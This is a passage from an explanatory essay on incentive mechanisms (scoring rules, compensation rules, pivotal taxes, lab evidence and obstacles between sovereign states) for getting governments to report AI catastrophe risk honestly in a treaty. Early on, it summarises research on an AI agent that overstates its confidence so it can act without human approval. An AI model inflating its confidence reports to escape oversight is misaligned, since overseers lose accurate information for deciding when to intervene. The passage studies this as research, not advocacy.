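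They also find that the number of observed outcomes limits what such payments can reveal. In their example, a regulator checks a drug company's claims by testing the drug on one patient. With that one result, the regulator can reward the company for honestly reporting the share of patients the drug helps, but not for reporting how sure it is of that share. With two patients, the regulator can also elicit the variance of the company's estimate. A treaty would have only one outcome to observe, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. It could reward a government for honestly reporting a 10% chance of catastrophe, but not for admitting that its experts' estimates ran from 1% to 40%.

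### When the report decides whether a programme goes ahead

The larger programme from the first example costs 90, charges each state 30 and is approved only if A reports at least 13%. Suppose A believes 12.9%. The programme would bring A a net gain of 34.5, and A can get it approved by overstating its belief by a tenth of a percentage point. The average penalty for that lie is K × 0.000001, so K would have to exceed $34 quadrillion to prevent it.

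Developers of AI systems face the same conflict when a system must state its confidence before it may act. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study an AI agent that earns one reward for accurate confidence reports and another for acting without human approval, which it may do if it reports high enough confidence. They prove that honesty can't be the agent's unique best choice under any rule that bases this permission on the report. Under the quadratic rule, the agent overstates its confidence by an amount that scales with the weight on autonomy divided by twice the weight on accuracy, which has the same form as A's s / (2K).

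The agent's supervisor can't easily avoid the problem by choosing a gentler rule. In the main case Lovén and colleagues analyse, a sharp threshold serves the supervisor best but also tempts the agent to exaggerate. Their experiment with language models confirmed all five of their predictions across 540 configurations, and they repeated it on two more families of models. They caution that their way of measuring inflates the largest effects.

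The number of observations needed to detect an exaggeration is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting one of three percentage points takes on the order of a thousand outcomes. A supervisor could collect that many from an AI agent that handles thousands of tasks, but a treaty on catastrophe would produce at most one.

### Compensation rules

An organiser who knows what an expert stands to gain from a decision can cancel the gain instead of trying to outweigh it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor choosing between a park and a rented banquet hall for a ceremony. She asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

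Suppose the forecaster gets $100 if the mayor rents the hall, and the mayor will rent it if the chance of rain is above 40%. The forecaster believes the chance is 39%. Under a quadratic rule with K at $1,000, reporting 41% costs her 40 cents on average and earns her $100. But if the mayor deducts $100 from the forecaster's payment whenever the hall is rented, her report affects only her score, and 39% is her best report.

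Boutilier calls a payment of this kind a compensation rule. He proves that it makes honesty a best choice if, and only if, the payment and the expert's own gain from the decision add up to a proper score. In the notation for proper scores used earlier, the payment must be

G(r) + G′(r) × (x − r) − b(r, x)

where b(r, x) is what the expert gains, when the outcome is x, from the decision that follows her report r. Honesty is her only best choice if the curve G bends everywhere. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her threshold in advance. She can announce the score and promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the decision she eventually makes.

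The forecaster may refuse to take part if she expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway. To prevent this, the mayor can pay her $100 for a ceremony in the park instead of deducting $100 for one in the hall. The incentives are the same, and the forecaster never does worse than under her favourite decision. This can cost the mayor as much as the difference between what the best and worst decisions are worth to the forecaster. Boutilier therefore advises asking experts whose interests in the decision are small or match the decision-maker's, or whom the decision-maker can compel to answer. A leading AI power meets none of these conditions, but other states may need its estimate most.

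Boutilier finds that when several self-interested experts are asked in turn, the subsidy needed to keep them honest and willing to take part generally grows in proportion to their number. States have no common treasury to pay this subsidy.

### What an honest burden would look like

If a programme is certain to go ahead, state A's only interest in what it reports is how much it will be charged. Cancelling that interest means refunding whatever part of the bill depends on the report, so the report no longer affects what A pays towards the programme.

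The total payment, including the burden, must therefore be a proper score. If a burden varies with the report but not with the outcome, subtracting it from a proper score never leaves a proper score. Suppose S(r, x) is a proper score for report r and outcome x, T(r) is a burden that depends only on the report, and S − T is also a proper score. In any proper score with curve G, the payment if the catastrophe happens minus the payment if it doesn't is G′(r), the slope of the curve. The burden is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and the curves for S and S − T have the same slope everywhere. They can differ only by a constant, so T must be the same for every report.

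An honest burden can rise with the reported risk if it also depends on the outcome. In one such rule, which is invented for illustration, a state that reports r pays h × √r at once and owes a further h / √r if the catastrophe happens. A state that believes p expects to pay

h × √r + p × h / √r

which is smallest when r = p. With h at 97.4, honest reports raise the 60 that the programme needs:

| State | Report | Pays now | Owes if the catastrophe happens |
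|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30.8 | 308 |
| B | 4% | 19.5 | 487 |
| C | 1% | 9.7 | 974 |

If A reported 7%, it would save 5 now, but its later debt would rise by 60. At A's own estimate of 10%, that increase would cost it 6 on average, so lying would lose it 1 overall.

The rule gives A a reason to report honestly only by imposing a debt due after the catastrophe, when nobody could collect it. Without that debt, every state would report zero. Each state would also expect to pay more in total than the programme is worth to it, so the rule as it stands fails the participation constraint. Tying the debt to an indicator event, such as an AI escape, would make it collectable, but the bills would then depend on how likely states thought an escape was.

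Cancelling A's interest in whether a programme goes ahead would be harder. A wants the programme because A would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The organiser could deduct the benefit that A reports, but then A would gain by reporting a smaller benefit if the programme would go ahead anyway. To leave A indifferent without relying on its report, the organiser would have to promise to pay A 1,000 if the catastrophe happened.

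### When the organiser knows a state's interests only roughly

An organiser can tell from the treaty what a state will owe but has to guess at its other interests, such as what a cap on the largest AI systems is worth to a state that is behind. Boutilier shows that if the organiser can place each of the expert's (here, the state's) possible gains within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The limit falls to δ if the organiser always assumes the same point in each range, such as the middle.

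Since a lie of size d costs K × d² under the quadratic rule, a state would misreport by at most the square root of δ / K. If the organiser knew A's interests to within δ = $1 billion and set K at $100 billion, the limit would be 10 percentage points, which is as large as A's estimate. To reduce the limit to one point, K would have to be $10 trillion.

The damage to the decision may still be small. A one-point lie by A changes its reported benefit by 5, so it can reverse the decision only if the true benefits are within 5 of the cost, and the group then loses less than 5. Boutilier suggests choosing a curve that bends most sharply near the thresholds where a decision changes, so that the organiser pays for accuracy only where it matters. This does more to protect the decision than to keep each state's bill accurate. When A reports 8.5% instead of 10%, it shifts 2.2 of the cost onto B and C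 even though the programme goes ahead as it should.

Asking a state to report its interests along with its forecast does not easily solve the problem. Boutilier mentions preliminary work with the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that no payment can generally keep an expert honest about both if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best.

### Scoring a future that nobody sees

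Boutilier's forecaster predicts the weather, which doesn't depend on where the mayor holds her ceremony, whereas a safety programme is supposed to change the risk being forecast. A's 10% is the risk without the programme, and A expects 5% with it. If the programme goes ahead, nobody learns what would have happened without it, so the organiser can't score the 10% forecast.

The organiser could score A's forecast of the risk with the programme in place, then double that forecast to set the bill. But to make its 10% estimate look like 7%, A would then report 3.5% instead of 5%. Because this misreport is half as large, the penalty falls to a quarter, and K would have to exceed about $22 trillion to deter it. The organiser would also have to know that the programme halves the risk, which states may dispute.

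If the states' reports decide whether the programme goes ahead, each state has to forecast the risk both with and without it, and the organiser can check only one of the two forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how an expert can exploit this. In its example, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are two thirds for solar and two fifths for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one in three chance. The company pays her for improving the forecast of the option it chooses. If she reports both forecasts honestly, the company chooses wind, where she has improved nothing, and she earns nothing. If she is honest about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she thinks is the worse option,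 and pays her for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that a market for such forecasts can make honesty strictly best only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The organiser also has to divide each score by the probability that its option would be chosen. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one exam question per student. If any question might be marked, and the assistant gives more weight to those less likely to be marked, students have no reason to neglect them.

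For a treaty, this would mean sometimes cancelling a programme the states had agreed was worthwhile. If they cancelled it one time in twenty, the expected cost would be only 0.75, since the programme's net gain is 15. But the organiser would have to multiply the scores for the forecast without the programme by twenty, so matching the penalty from a K of 5,600 would take payments on a scale of $112 trillion. A smaller chance of cancellation would require larger payments. Chen and colleagues doubt that a decision-maker could credibly commit to choosing at random, and ministers who believed a programme would prevent a catastrophe would probably refuse to let a lottery cancel it.

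The result also assumes that the experts don't care which option wins. Random choice helps a little when they do care, because a tiny lie then only slightly raises the chance of approval instead of securing the whole programme. But that small gain still outweighs the far smaller penalty for a tiny lie, so a state would still shade its report.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) scores forecasts against a substitute for the outcome, so the decision-maker doesn't have to choose at random. Experts forecast what evidence held by the decision-maker shows, and she can score them whatever she decides. In a treaty, states might forecast the result of a test that a neutral laboratory had run on an AI system and kept sealed. The organiser could pay them within weeks, while everyone could still use the money.

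A noisy test weakens the penalty, though. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, each piece of evidence is right two times in three. If the laboratory's test were that reliable, a state that thought the system 10% likely to be dangerous would expect an alarming result 36.7% of the time. A state claiming 7% would have to forecast 35.7%. The lie would then shift the forecast by one point instead of three, so the penalty would fall to a ninth, and K would have to be about $50 trillion to outweigh A's saving of 5. The method also requires that the experts don't collude with whoever holds the evidence, which might be difficult to ensure if the laboratory belonged to a member state.

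### Paying for advice with shares in the result

An organiser could ask for a recommendation instead of forecasts and give the adviser a share of the outcome. Chen and colleagues note that a company can follow such advice every time, without ever choosing at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* finds that an adviser can be paid to honestly name the best option and say how good it is on average, but that no payment can also reward accurate forecasts of particular outcomes without weakening the incentive to recommend the best option.

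For example, suppose the best option has ten equally likely outcomes, while a different option is certain to lead to one bad outcome. Under a quadratic scoring rule, the adviser expects a score of 1 for recommending the bad option, because its result is easy to predict, and only 0.1 for recommending the best.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution, the adviser buys shares in the project at a rising price and stops when the next share costs more than he thinks it is worth, so the number he buys reveals how good he thinks the project is. Suppose each share pays $1 if no serious AI incident occurs within five years, and the price rises evenly from zero to $1 over 100 billion shares. A state that thinks its recommended programme has a 96% chance of avoiding such an incident buys 96 billion shares and expects a profit of $46.1 billion. It would expect $44.2 billion under a programme with a 94%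 chance.

If the safer programme cost the state's own laboratories $10 billion more, the extra $1.9 billion wouldn't persuade it to recommend that programme. The organiser would have to offer about 526 billion shares. A finite stake is enough because the state has to choose one programme or the other and can't adjust its choice slightly. But with that many shares, the state would expect a profit of about $240 billion, which the organiser would have to recover through an entry fee that didn't depend on the advice. The pivotal tax instead aligns interests by charging a state for the losses its report causes the others.

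Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when there are several advisers, in general none of them can be allowed to profit if the project fails, so advisers must not sell the shares short. The zero-sum scoring scheme breaks this rule, because with K at $100 billion, an honest A would receive about $14 billion if the catastrophe happened. That payment hardly matters if the catastrophe would cost A $1,000 billion, but it could matter for a minor incident. A state advising on safety rules would also have to give up any bet that paid out after an AI incident.

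### Warnings that change the risk

A forecast can also change the outcome directly, without any formal decision. A newspaper's forecast of a bank run, for example, affects how many customers withdraw their money. A government's warning might lead companies to take more care, or make rivals hurry. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if the forecaster still believes it after making it. In one of their examples, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once made.

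Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, the forecast that earns the most can differ from the honest one, and that under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, it almost always does. Suppose the risk would be 12% if A said nothing, and each percentage point in A's public forecast reduced it by a fifth of a point. The honest forecast is 10%, because forecasting 10% lowers the risk to 10%. But under the quadratic rule A earns the most by forecasting 15.7%, which lowers the risk to 8.9%. A loses some reward because its forecast is almost seven points too high, but it gains more because the rarer event is easier to predict.

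If warnings instead spurred a race, A would understate the risk. Suppose the risk were 8% if A forecast zero, and rose by 0.2 percentage points for each percentage point A forecast. The honest forecast would again be 10%, but A would earn the most by forecasting zero, even though it would then believe the risk was 8%. In both cases the score rewards A for lowering the risk, which other states might welcome. But they couldn't use either forecast to set burdens, and to correct it they would have to know how strongly A thought its forecast affected the risk.

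For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule can bring the best-paid forecast as close to the honest one as the organiser likes, but accuracy then matters far more at some probabilities than at others. With the influence in the example, keeping the error below 0.01 on their measure would make accuracy about 11 times as important near a probability of two thirds as near one half, and keeping it below 0.001 would make it about 17 billion times as important. With three or more outcomes, such as no incident, a serious incident and a catastrophe, no rule can make the error as small as the organiser likes. In their simulations with five outcomes and the quadratic rule, the best-paid forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by about 0.1 on average.

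They also describe procedures that do lead to honest forecasts, by scoring each forecast as if it couldn't affect the event. An organiser could publish A's latest figure, ask A for the risk given that figure, and repeat. In the first example, starting from 12%, A would answer 9.6%, then 10.08%, then 9.98%, and settle at 10%. The method works only if A treats each published figure as fixed, although A knows that its next answer will replace it. A market of many small traders comes close to the same result, because none of them can move the price enough to affect the event. A large state could, and the effect of its warnings on other governments may be the main reason it publishes a forecast.

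## Do people report honestly when theory says it pays?

The proofs behind scoring rules and pivotal taxes assume that participants work out which report pays best and then make it. Economists have tested this in laboratories, mostly on students, by giving each participant a known probability or value and checking whether they report it. Many don't, even when honesty would earn them the most.

### A better chance of a prize

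Under the quadratic rule, someone who dislikes risk has a reason to move her report towards 50%, because a report of 50% pays three quarters of K whatever happens. The binarized scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published in 2013, removes that reason. It uses the same formula to set her chance of winning a fixed prize, rather than the size of her payment. A person who reports r wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. Because she gets either the prize or nothing, even a cautious person should want the highest overall chance of winning, and an honest report gives her that. Many experimenters soon preferred it to the quadratic rule.

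*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the rule on 299 undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn. The students saw the chance of red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and reported how likely they thought red was. They could get the best chance of winning the $8 prize just by repeating the number on the screen.

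The experimenters told every student that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. The versions of the experiment differed in what else students learned about the payment.

| Further information | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
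| A description in words of how the prize draw worked | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Both groups that saw the chances of winning misreported more often than the two that didn't. Among students who saw the chances without a calculator, 15% reported accurately in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who got no further information. In a fifth version, where students learned their chances only after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

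Part of the explanation is that small lies cost very little. If red is 80% likely, a student who reports 80% wins 84% of the time and one who reports 70% wins 83% of the time, so a ten-point lie costs 8 cents on average. The lie also protects the student somewhat, because it raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue and lowers it only from 96% to 91% if the urn is red. One student said he mostly stuck to 50–50 because it gave him a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up. When the true chance wasn't 50%, more than half of the false reports lay between the true chance and 50%.

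Misunderstanding explains some of the rest. Danz and colleagues estimate that, for chances other than 50%, about 38% of the false reports in the first version came from the task itself, since students made about that many even without seeing any incentives. About 25% came from difficulty combining the two chances of winning, which the calculator fixed, and the other 37% came from something else about the incentives. The calculator mainly helped students who scored well on a test of careful reasoning.

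### A test of whether a rule works in practice

Danz and colleagues propose two conditions that any rule should meet before researchers rely on it. People should report more honestly when they know the incentives than when they don't. When people choose directly among the payments, without any mention of beliefs, most should pick the one that is best for them in theory.

The binarized rule failed the first condition in the urn experiment. To test the second, the researchers had 162 participants choose from 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket, that offered the same payments as the rule. Participants were told the chance that the red ticket would count. When that chance was 20%, about half chose a pair with more equal chances of winning than the best pair, and another fifth chose one that was too lopsided. The quadratic rule also failed the first condition. In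 an online experiment with 60 students in each group, for chances other than 50%, 39.2% of reports were false among students who knew the incentives and 25.6% among those who didn't.

This bias would matter for a burden-sharing rule, because it makes reports of different beliefs more similar. The researchers describe each report as a weighted average of the true chance and 50%. When the true chance was 20% or 80%, the weight on 50% was about 29%. If governments put the same weight on 50%, A would report about 21.6% instead of 10%, B 17.3% instead of 4%, and C 15.2% instead of 1%. A's belief is ten times C's, but its report would be less than one and a half times C's. Under the proportional split, C's bill would rise from 4 to about 17, although the programme is worth only 5 to C. These figures are not a prediction, since the students never had to report a stated chance as low as 1%. But the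 pull towards the middle was stronger at 20% than at 30%, and the protection it buys costs less as the true chance gets smaller.

A second study found the same distortion in beliefs that people formed for themselves. It repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition with 147 Californian students, who estimated their own chances of winning an addition contest. Among students who didn't see the incentives, men put their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did. Among those who did see them, the gap was about 4 points and wasn't statistically significant. A treaty secretariat that collected risk estimates under such a rule could likewise conclude that governments agreed when they didn't.

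Later work mostly supports these findings. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, studied a different method, in which participants in effect name the chance of winning a lottery that they would find as good as a bet on the event. False reports again became more common when participants learned the incentives, although they spent the same time on the task. Sun attributes this to misunderstanding. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed the experimental tests and concluded that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage honesty. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, re-analysed the data from the urn experiment. A re-analysis can catch mistakes in the original analysis, but it can't show whether other people would behave as the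 Pittsburgh students did.

Hiding the incentives would not work for a treaty, because a finance ministry would ask for the payment formula before signing. The students who got no further information could ask for it at the end, but only one of the 60 did.

### The pivotal tax in the laboratory

The pivotal tax makes honesty a dominant strategy, yet it did worse than scoring rules in early experiments. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac ran a series of simple tests, described in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods* (2000). *The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited* (Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber, 2011) reports that fewer than 10% of the participants in those tests revealed their true value for the public good, and that they didn't improve with practice. The failure caused larger losses than Attiyeh and colleagues had expected from earlier research, and they could not explain it.

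Mori and Kawagoe (2001) blame the many false reports that do just as well as the true one. States A, B and C each have many such reports. With equal shares and honest partners, A ends up 15 better off whether it reports a risk of 7%, 10% or 100%, because the programme goes ahead and A's tax stays at 15. B breaks even with any report from 1% upwards. C loses 15 whatever it reports. Honesty protects each state if its partners' reports turn out differently, but a state learning by trial and error would not see this in its results. When Mori and Kawagoe gave participants detailed payoff tables along with the rule, nearly half chose the dominant strategy.

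Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out that the tax can also have several equilibria, some with the wrong outcome. Suppose all three states report no risk. Each then has a reported net value of −20, and the programme is rejected. A could get it approved only by paying a tax of 40 on top of its share of 20, for a benefit of 50, so A has no reason to change its report. Neither do B and C, so the programme is rejected even though it is worthwhile.

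A rule that has no equilibrium with a bad outcome removes this second defect. *Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) compared the pivotal tax with a Groves rule of this kind for a public good that could be provided in different amounts. Each participant had an ideal amount and did worse with more or less. A false report then moves the amount away from what the participant wants, so it no longer does as well as the truth. Participants reached the dominant-strategy outcome 50% of the time under the pivotal tax and 81% under the other rule. They had payoff tables in both cases, so the difference isn't due to better explanations.

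The version of the AI programme that can grow or shrink would have the same advantage. If the organiser chose the spending that maximised total reported benefits minus cost, and paid each state by Groves's formula, A would lose about $580 million by reporting 9% instead of 10%. Under the yes-or-no programme, A loses nothing by making the same false report. The incentive to report honestly is still weak close to the truth, because A would lose only about $7 million by reporting 9.9%.

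### Collusion in practice

Gantner and colleagues tested whether groups would exploit the pivotal tax, as Green and Laffont's theorem shows they can. They put 80 participants at the University of Innsbruck into groups of five, each with a majority of three and a minority of two. Everyone knew everyone's values. The groups voted on four projects in each of ten rounds. One project gave each minority member 40 and cost each majority member 20, a net gain of 20 for the group. Another gave each majority member 10 and cost each minority member 40, a net loss of 50.

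If all three majority members reported the most extreme values, they could always get their way on both projects and nobody would pay a tax. This strategy was simple, but they rarely managed it without communication. Groups chose the efficient combination of projects in 35% of rounds, and in 54% of the last three. Honesty doesn't explain these efficient choices, because only 9% to 21% of reports matched the participant's true value, depending on the project and the side. Many other reports were one step too high, which was also a dominant strategy. Together, the two kinds made up between a third and a half of the majority's reports.

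In the other half of the experiment, members of each side could chat with one another for five minutes, far less than allied governments talk. The majority's preferred combination won in 63% of the first three rounds and 92% of the last three. The chat helped the majority coordinate and let members who understood the trick teach those who didn't. Members mentioned that the outcome was unfair to the minority in only three of the eight majority groups, and they soon dropped the subject.

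*The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* reports an experiment comparing the tax with a much simpler method, in which each participant offers money towards a project. Voluntary offers did better on efficiency, on total surplus and on leaving nobody worse off, which suggests that the tax may not be worth its complexity. But the participants all knew one another's payoffs. Economic theory predicts the opposite result when participants don't know one another's values, and governments don't know one another's beliefs.

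### Penalties that help a group settle

Groves and Ledyard's scheme, which penalises requests far from the average, raises a different problem, because participants have to find its equilibrium by adjusting to one another. The theory doesn't specify the size of the penalty, and suggests only that participants will stop responding if it is too high. Chen and Plott (1996) tried different sizes in the laboratory. Groups settled quickly at the predicted requests when the penalty was large, but didn't settle there when it was small.

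In the three-state example, the size of the penalty affects how quickly the states reach equilibrium, and whether they reach it at all. If every state makes the best reply to the others' last requests, each round closes about 14% of the remaining distance to the equilibrium at the scale used earlier. If the penalty is ten times larger, each state mostly copies the average of the others, and a round closes about 1.5%. If it is a hundred times smaller than the original, the states overshoot by more each time and never settle. An organiser would have to choose the scale before knowing how strongly each state's benefit falls as spending rises, and governments that met once a year would have few rounds to correct a bad choice.

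### Making the rule easier to follow

Practice, like explanation, can improve on these results. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) compared several versions of a mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy. Participants did much better when they received feedback on provisional reports before making final ones. They did no better with an "obviously strategy-proof" version, in which even the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of lying. This is surprising because the economist Shengwu Li proposed that property in 2017 to make it easier for people to recognise that honesty is their best strategy.

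A treaty organisation could let governments enter provisional estimates and see the resulting decision and payments before committing. But allies could also learn from these trial rounds how to coordinate. Gantner and colleagues describe an experiment on a voting rule by Sebastian Kube and Clemens Puppe, in which few people manipulated the vote when they knew only the other voter's preferences, but many more did when they knew how the other voter had voted.

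### What carries over to governments

Governments have economists who can calculate the best report, so misunderstanding should matter less than it did among students. The stakes are also larger. With K at $100 billion, a ten-point lie under the quadratic rule would cost a state $1 billion on average, which its finance ministry would notice, but small lies would still cost very little.

Expert staff would help a state lie as much as they would help it report honestly. Under the proportional split, A's economists would soon find that reporting 7% saves A $5 billion. The students in the urn experiment had nothing to gain from a false report, so their errors came from confusion or caution. The laboratory results are therefore good evidence that a sound rule can fail to produce honesty by itself, but we can learn little from them about how far a skilled government would understate the danger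 when lying pays.

A government may also not have a single belief to report. Suppose A's intelligence agency puts the risk at 10% and its industry ministry puts it at 1%. They might agree to report 5.5%. Under the quadratic rule, with K at $100 billion, each would expect to lose about $200 million by reporting the compromise instead of its own figure, and $810 million by reporting the other's, so both have reason to accept the compromise. The proof that the rule rewards honesty assumes one forecaster with one probability, so it doesn't show that a divided government will report honestly. The reward would also go to the treasury, while the officials who drafted the report might care more about their minister's opinion of it.

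Danz and colleagues doubt that even individuals hold exact probabilities, and suggest asking coarser questions with stronger incentives, such as whether a belief lies above a cutoff. This might suit a divided cabinet, whose members could agree that the risk is above 2% without agreeing on a number. A state whose belief is close to the cutoff would still lose little by lying about which side it was on.

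### An experiment with teams

An experiment could come closer to the situation of governments if teams played the part of states and each team's report determined how much it paid. Suppose there are three teams of three people, and each team starts with some money and its own urn of red and white balls. At the end, the experimenter draws one ball from each urn, and a team that gets a red ball loses most of its money. Beforehand, each team privately sees several balls from its urn, so the experimenter can calculate what probability the team should give to drawing red. The teams then report their probabilities and decide whether to buy a programme that halves the risk for all of them.

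Some groups would pay in proportion to the risk they report, as A, B and C do. Others would pay the same way but also earn a quadratic score, and a third set would face the pivotal tax. In a control group, the programme would always go ahead and every team would pay an equal share, so any false report would be a mistake. Understatement beyond the control group's level would show how much of the lying in the other groups was deliberate.

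Further versions could add features of real governments. The experimenter could pay one member of each team for a low bill and another for accuracy, and have the third sign the report. Allied teams could talk to each other. The experimenter could also cancel the score of any team that drew a red ball. Theory predicts that teams paid only by the score would then report no risk at all. Treaty negotiators and finance officials could play some of the games, to test whether professional experience makes reports more honest or only makes misreporting more profitable.

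Such a study would need many more groups than the eight per version that Gantner and colleagues used. If groups bought a worthwhile programme half the time under one rule and 80% of the time under another, an experimenter would need about 40 groups under each rule, or 720 people in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The urns also leave out the important case in which two governments have seen the same evidence and still disagree about AI. No experimenter knows what either government really believes, so nobody could check their reports.

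## What blocks these schemes between sovereign states

Governments negotiating over AI have no equivalent of the laboratory experimenter, who supplies the money, keeps whatever the participants lose and pays them at the end. Any government can walk away, whereas laboratory participants have already agreed to the rules. Governments may also want to hide their estimates for reasons that no payment formula can offset.

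### States can refuse to join

Suppose state A wants state C to give up a line of AI development. The halt is worth v to A and would cost C an amount c, both in billions of dollars. Each government knows only its own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Whenever v is larger than c, they should make a deal in which A compensates C.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can produce every worthwhile deal if both sides join willingly, report honestly and get no outside money. If A's benefit were a dollar higher, A could still report the lower figure, get the same deal on the same terms, and be a dollar better off whenever the deal went through. A rule that gets honest reports therefore has to leave A at least that much extra. The chance of a deal is v/100, so A's expected gain has to rise by v/100 for each extra dollar of benefit,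 which brings it to v²/200, or 16.7 on average. By the same reasoning, C's expected gain has to average 16.7. But all the worthwhile deals together are worth only 16.7 on average, so an outsider would have to add another 16.7.

Without that money, the best the two states can do is sign only when the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 25, which happens 28% of the time instead of 50%. Their average joint gain falls from 16.7 to 14.1. The loss is modest because the deals they miss are the least valuable. The problem disappears if both sides know in advance that a deal is worthwhile. For example, if A's benefit were certainly above 60 and C's cost certainly below 40, a fixed price of 50 would suit both, and neither would have to report anything.

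George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that the loss can be much larger in a big group when every member can veto the public good. Suppose each state is equally likely to value a programme at 20 or 4, and the programme costs 8 per state. A state that values it at 4 will pay at most 4. A state that values it at 20 could claim to value it at 4, so it will pay more only if its honest report makes the programme more likely to go ahead. In a large group, one report hardly changes that chance. The organiser can therefore collect little more than 4 from any state, half the programme's cost per state.

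| Number of states | Chance that the programme is worth its cost | Highest chance that it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 71% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 21% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1.6% |

The results in the last column hold for any voluntary, self-financing rule that gets states to report honestly, provided that the cost grows with the number of members. A research programme that cost 60 however many states joined would avoid this problem, since fifteen states could cover it by paying 4 each. A pause in AI development would have the problem, because each new member has its own laboratories to restrain.

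Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson (2000) studied the case in which no state has a veto, so the others can go ahead without any that stay out. They assumed that the states that join have no secrets from one another and always bargain efficiently, but found that the group still usually fails to fund a shared programme. Suppose six identical states each value a programme at 25, and it costs 60. Any three could fund it by paying 20 each, for a net gain of 5. The other three would gain 25 without paying, so each state would rather stay out and let three others fund it.

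If nothing determines which three states should pay, each may join at random, with the probability that makes joining and staying out equally attractive. Here that probability is 23%, so at least three states join only 14% of the time, although the six together value the programme at 150. With twelve such states, at least three join only 8% of the time.

Free-riding of this kind is probably less of a problem between the United States and China, since neither is likely to halt its most advanced work while the other continues. Each in effect has a veto, so their problem is closer to the one Myerson and Satterthwaite describe. The smaller AI powers are closer to the states in Dixit and Olson.

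The schemes that set burdens directly are the most vulnerable to states staying out. Under the pivotal tax with equal shares, C would lose by joining, so it would stay out. Under Lindahl prices, C would gain by joining but gain more by staying out, because A and B would carry on without it.

States might join prepaid bets and zero-sum scoring voluntarily, since none expects to lose by joining. But a state could join either one and still refuse to pay for safety. The contingent contract, which lets state C choose between paying 4 now and paying 20 after an AI escape, reveals C's beliefs only if C has already accepted that it owes something. Otherwise, C can refuse both options.

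### Nobody to hold the money

Several of the schemes need a party outside the group to supply money or take a surplus. The pivotal tax with equal shares leaves a surplus of 15 that no state in the group may receive. The version in which no state loses runs a deficit of 20. Boutilier's compensation rule needs a subsidy that grows with the number of self-interested experts, and the deals between A and C would need an average subsidy of 16.7.

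Having the World Bank hold the tax revenue could distort states' reports, because the governments that would pay the tax also own the Bank. A state that expected to benefit from the Bank's extra income would have the same reason to misreport as one that received a refund of the tax.

Destroying the tax money is difficult. If A paid in its own currency and the organiser destroyed it, A could issue the same amount again and lose almost nothing, so the tax would no longer discourage A from exaggerating. A would have to pay in something it couldn't print, such as gold or another country's currency, and whoever issued that currency would gain from its destruction.

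If the three states covered a deficit of 20 themselves, each would consider its share when deciding what to report, and honesty would no longer be its best choice. States do sometimes agree to pay into a common fund. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, richer countries finance a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes. Their contributions follow the UN scale, so a donor cannot cut its bill by claiming to worry less about ozone. A similar fund could pay for safety work, but it could cover an honesty scheme's deficit only if its donors had no say in the reports that determined the size of that deficit.

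Lindahl prices and zero-sum scoring avoid this obstacle because their payments balance. The payments also balance in the schemes of Groves and Ledyard and of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, but these schemes achieve only a weaker kind of honesty.

### Nobody to collect a later debt

Other schemes fail because they depend on a state paying later, when it may no longer want to. Canada's departure from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, shows how easily a state can avoid paying. Canada ratified the treaty in 2002 and promised to keep its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 at 6% below their 1990 level. In 2009 its emissions were about 17% above that level.

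On 12 December 2011 Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that the country would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. He said buying enough foreign emission credits to comply would cost about C$14 billion, or C$1,600 per family. Kent was defending his decision, so the figure may be high. The treaty allowed any member to leave on a year's notice. Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the five-year period ended, so the country never had to buy the credits.

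Staying in would not have guaranteed payment either. A member that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, and could not sell credits in the meantime. But this penalty mattered only to members that accepted a target for the next period, and Japan and Russia declined one.

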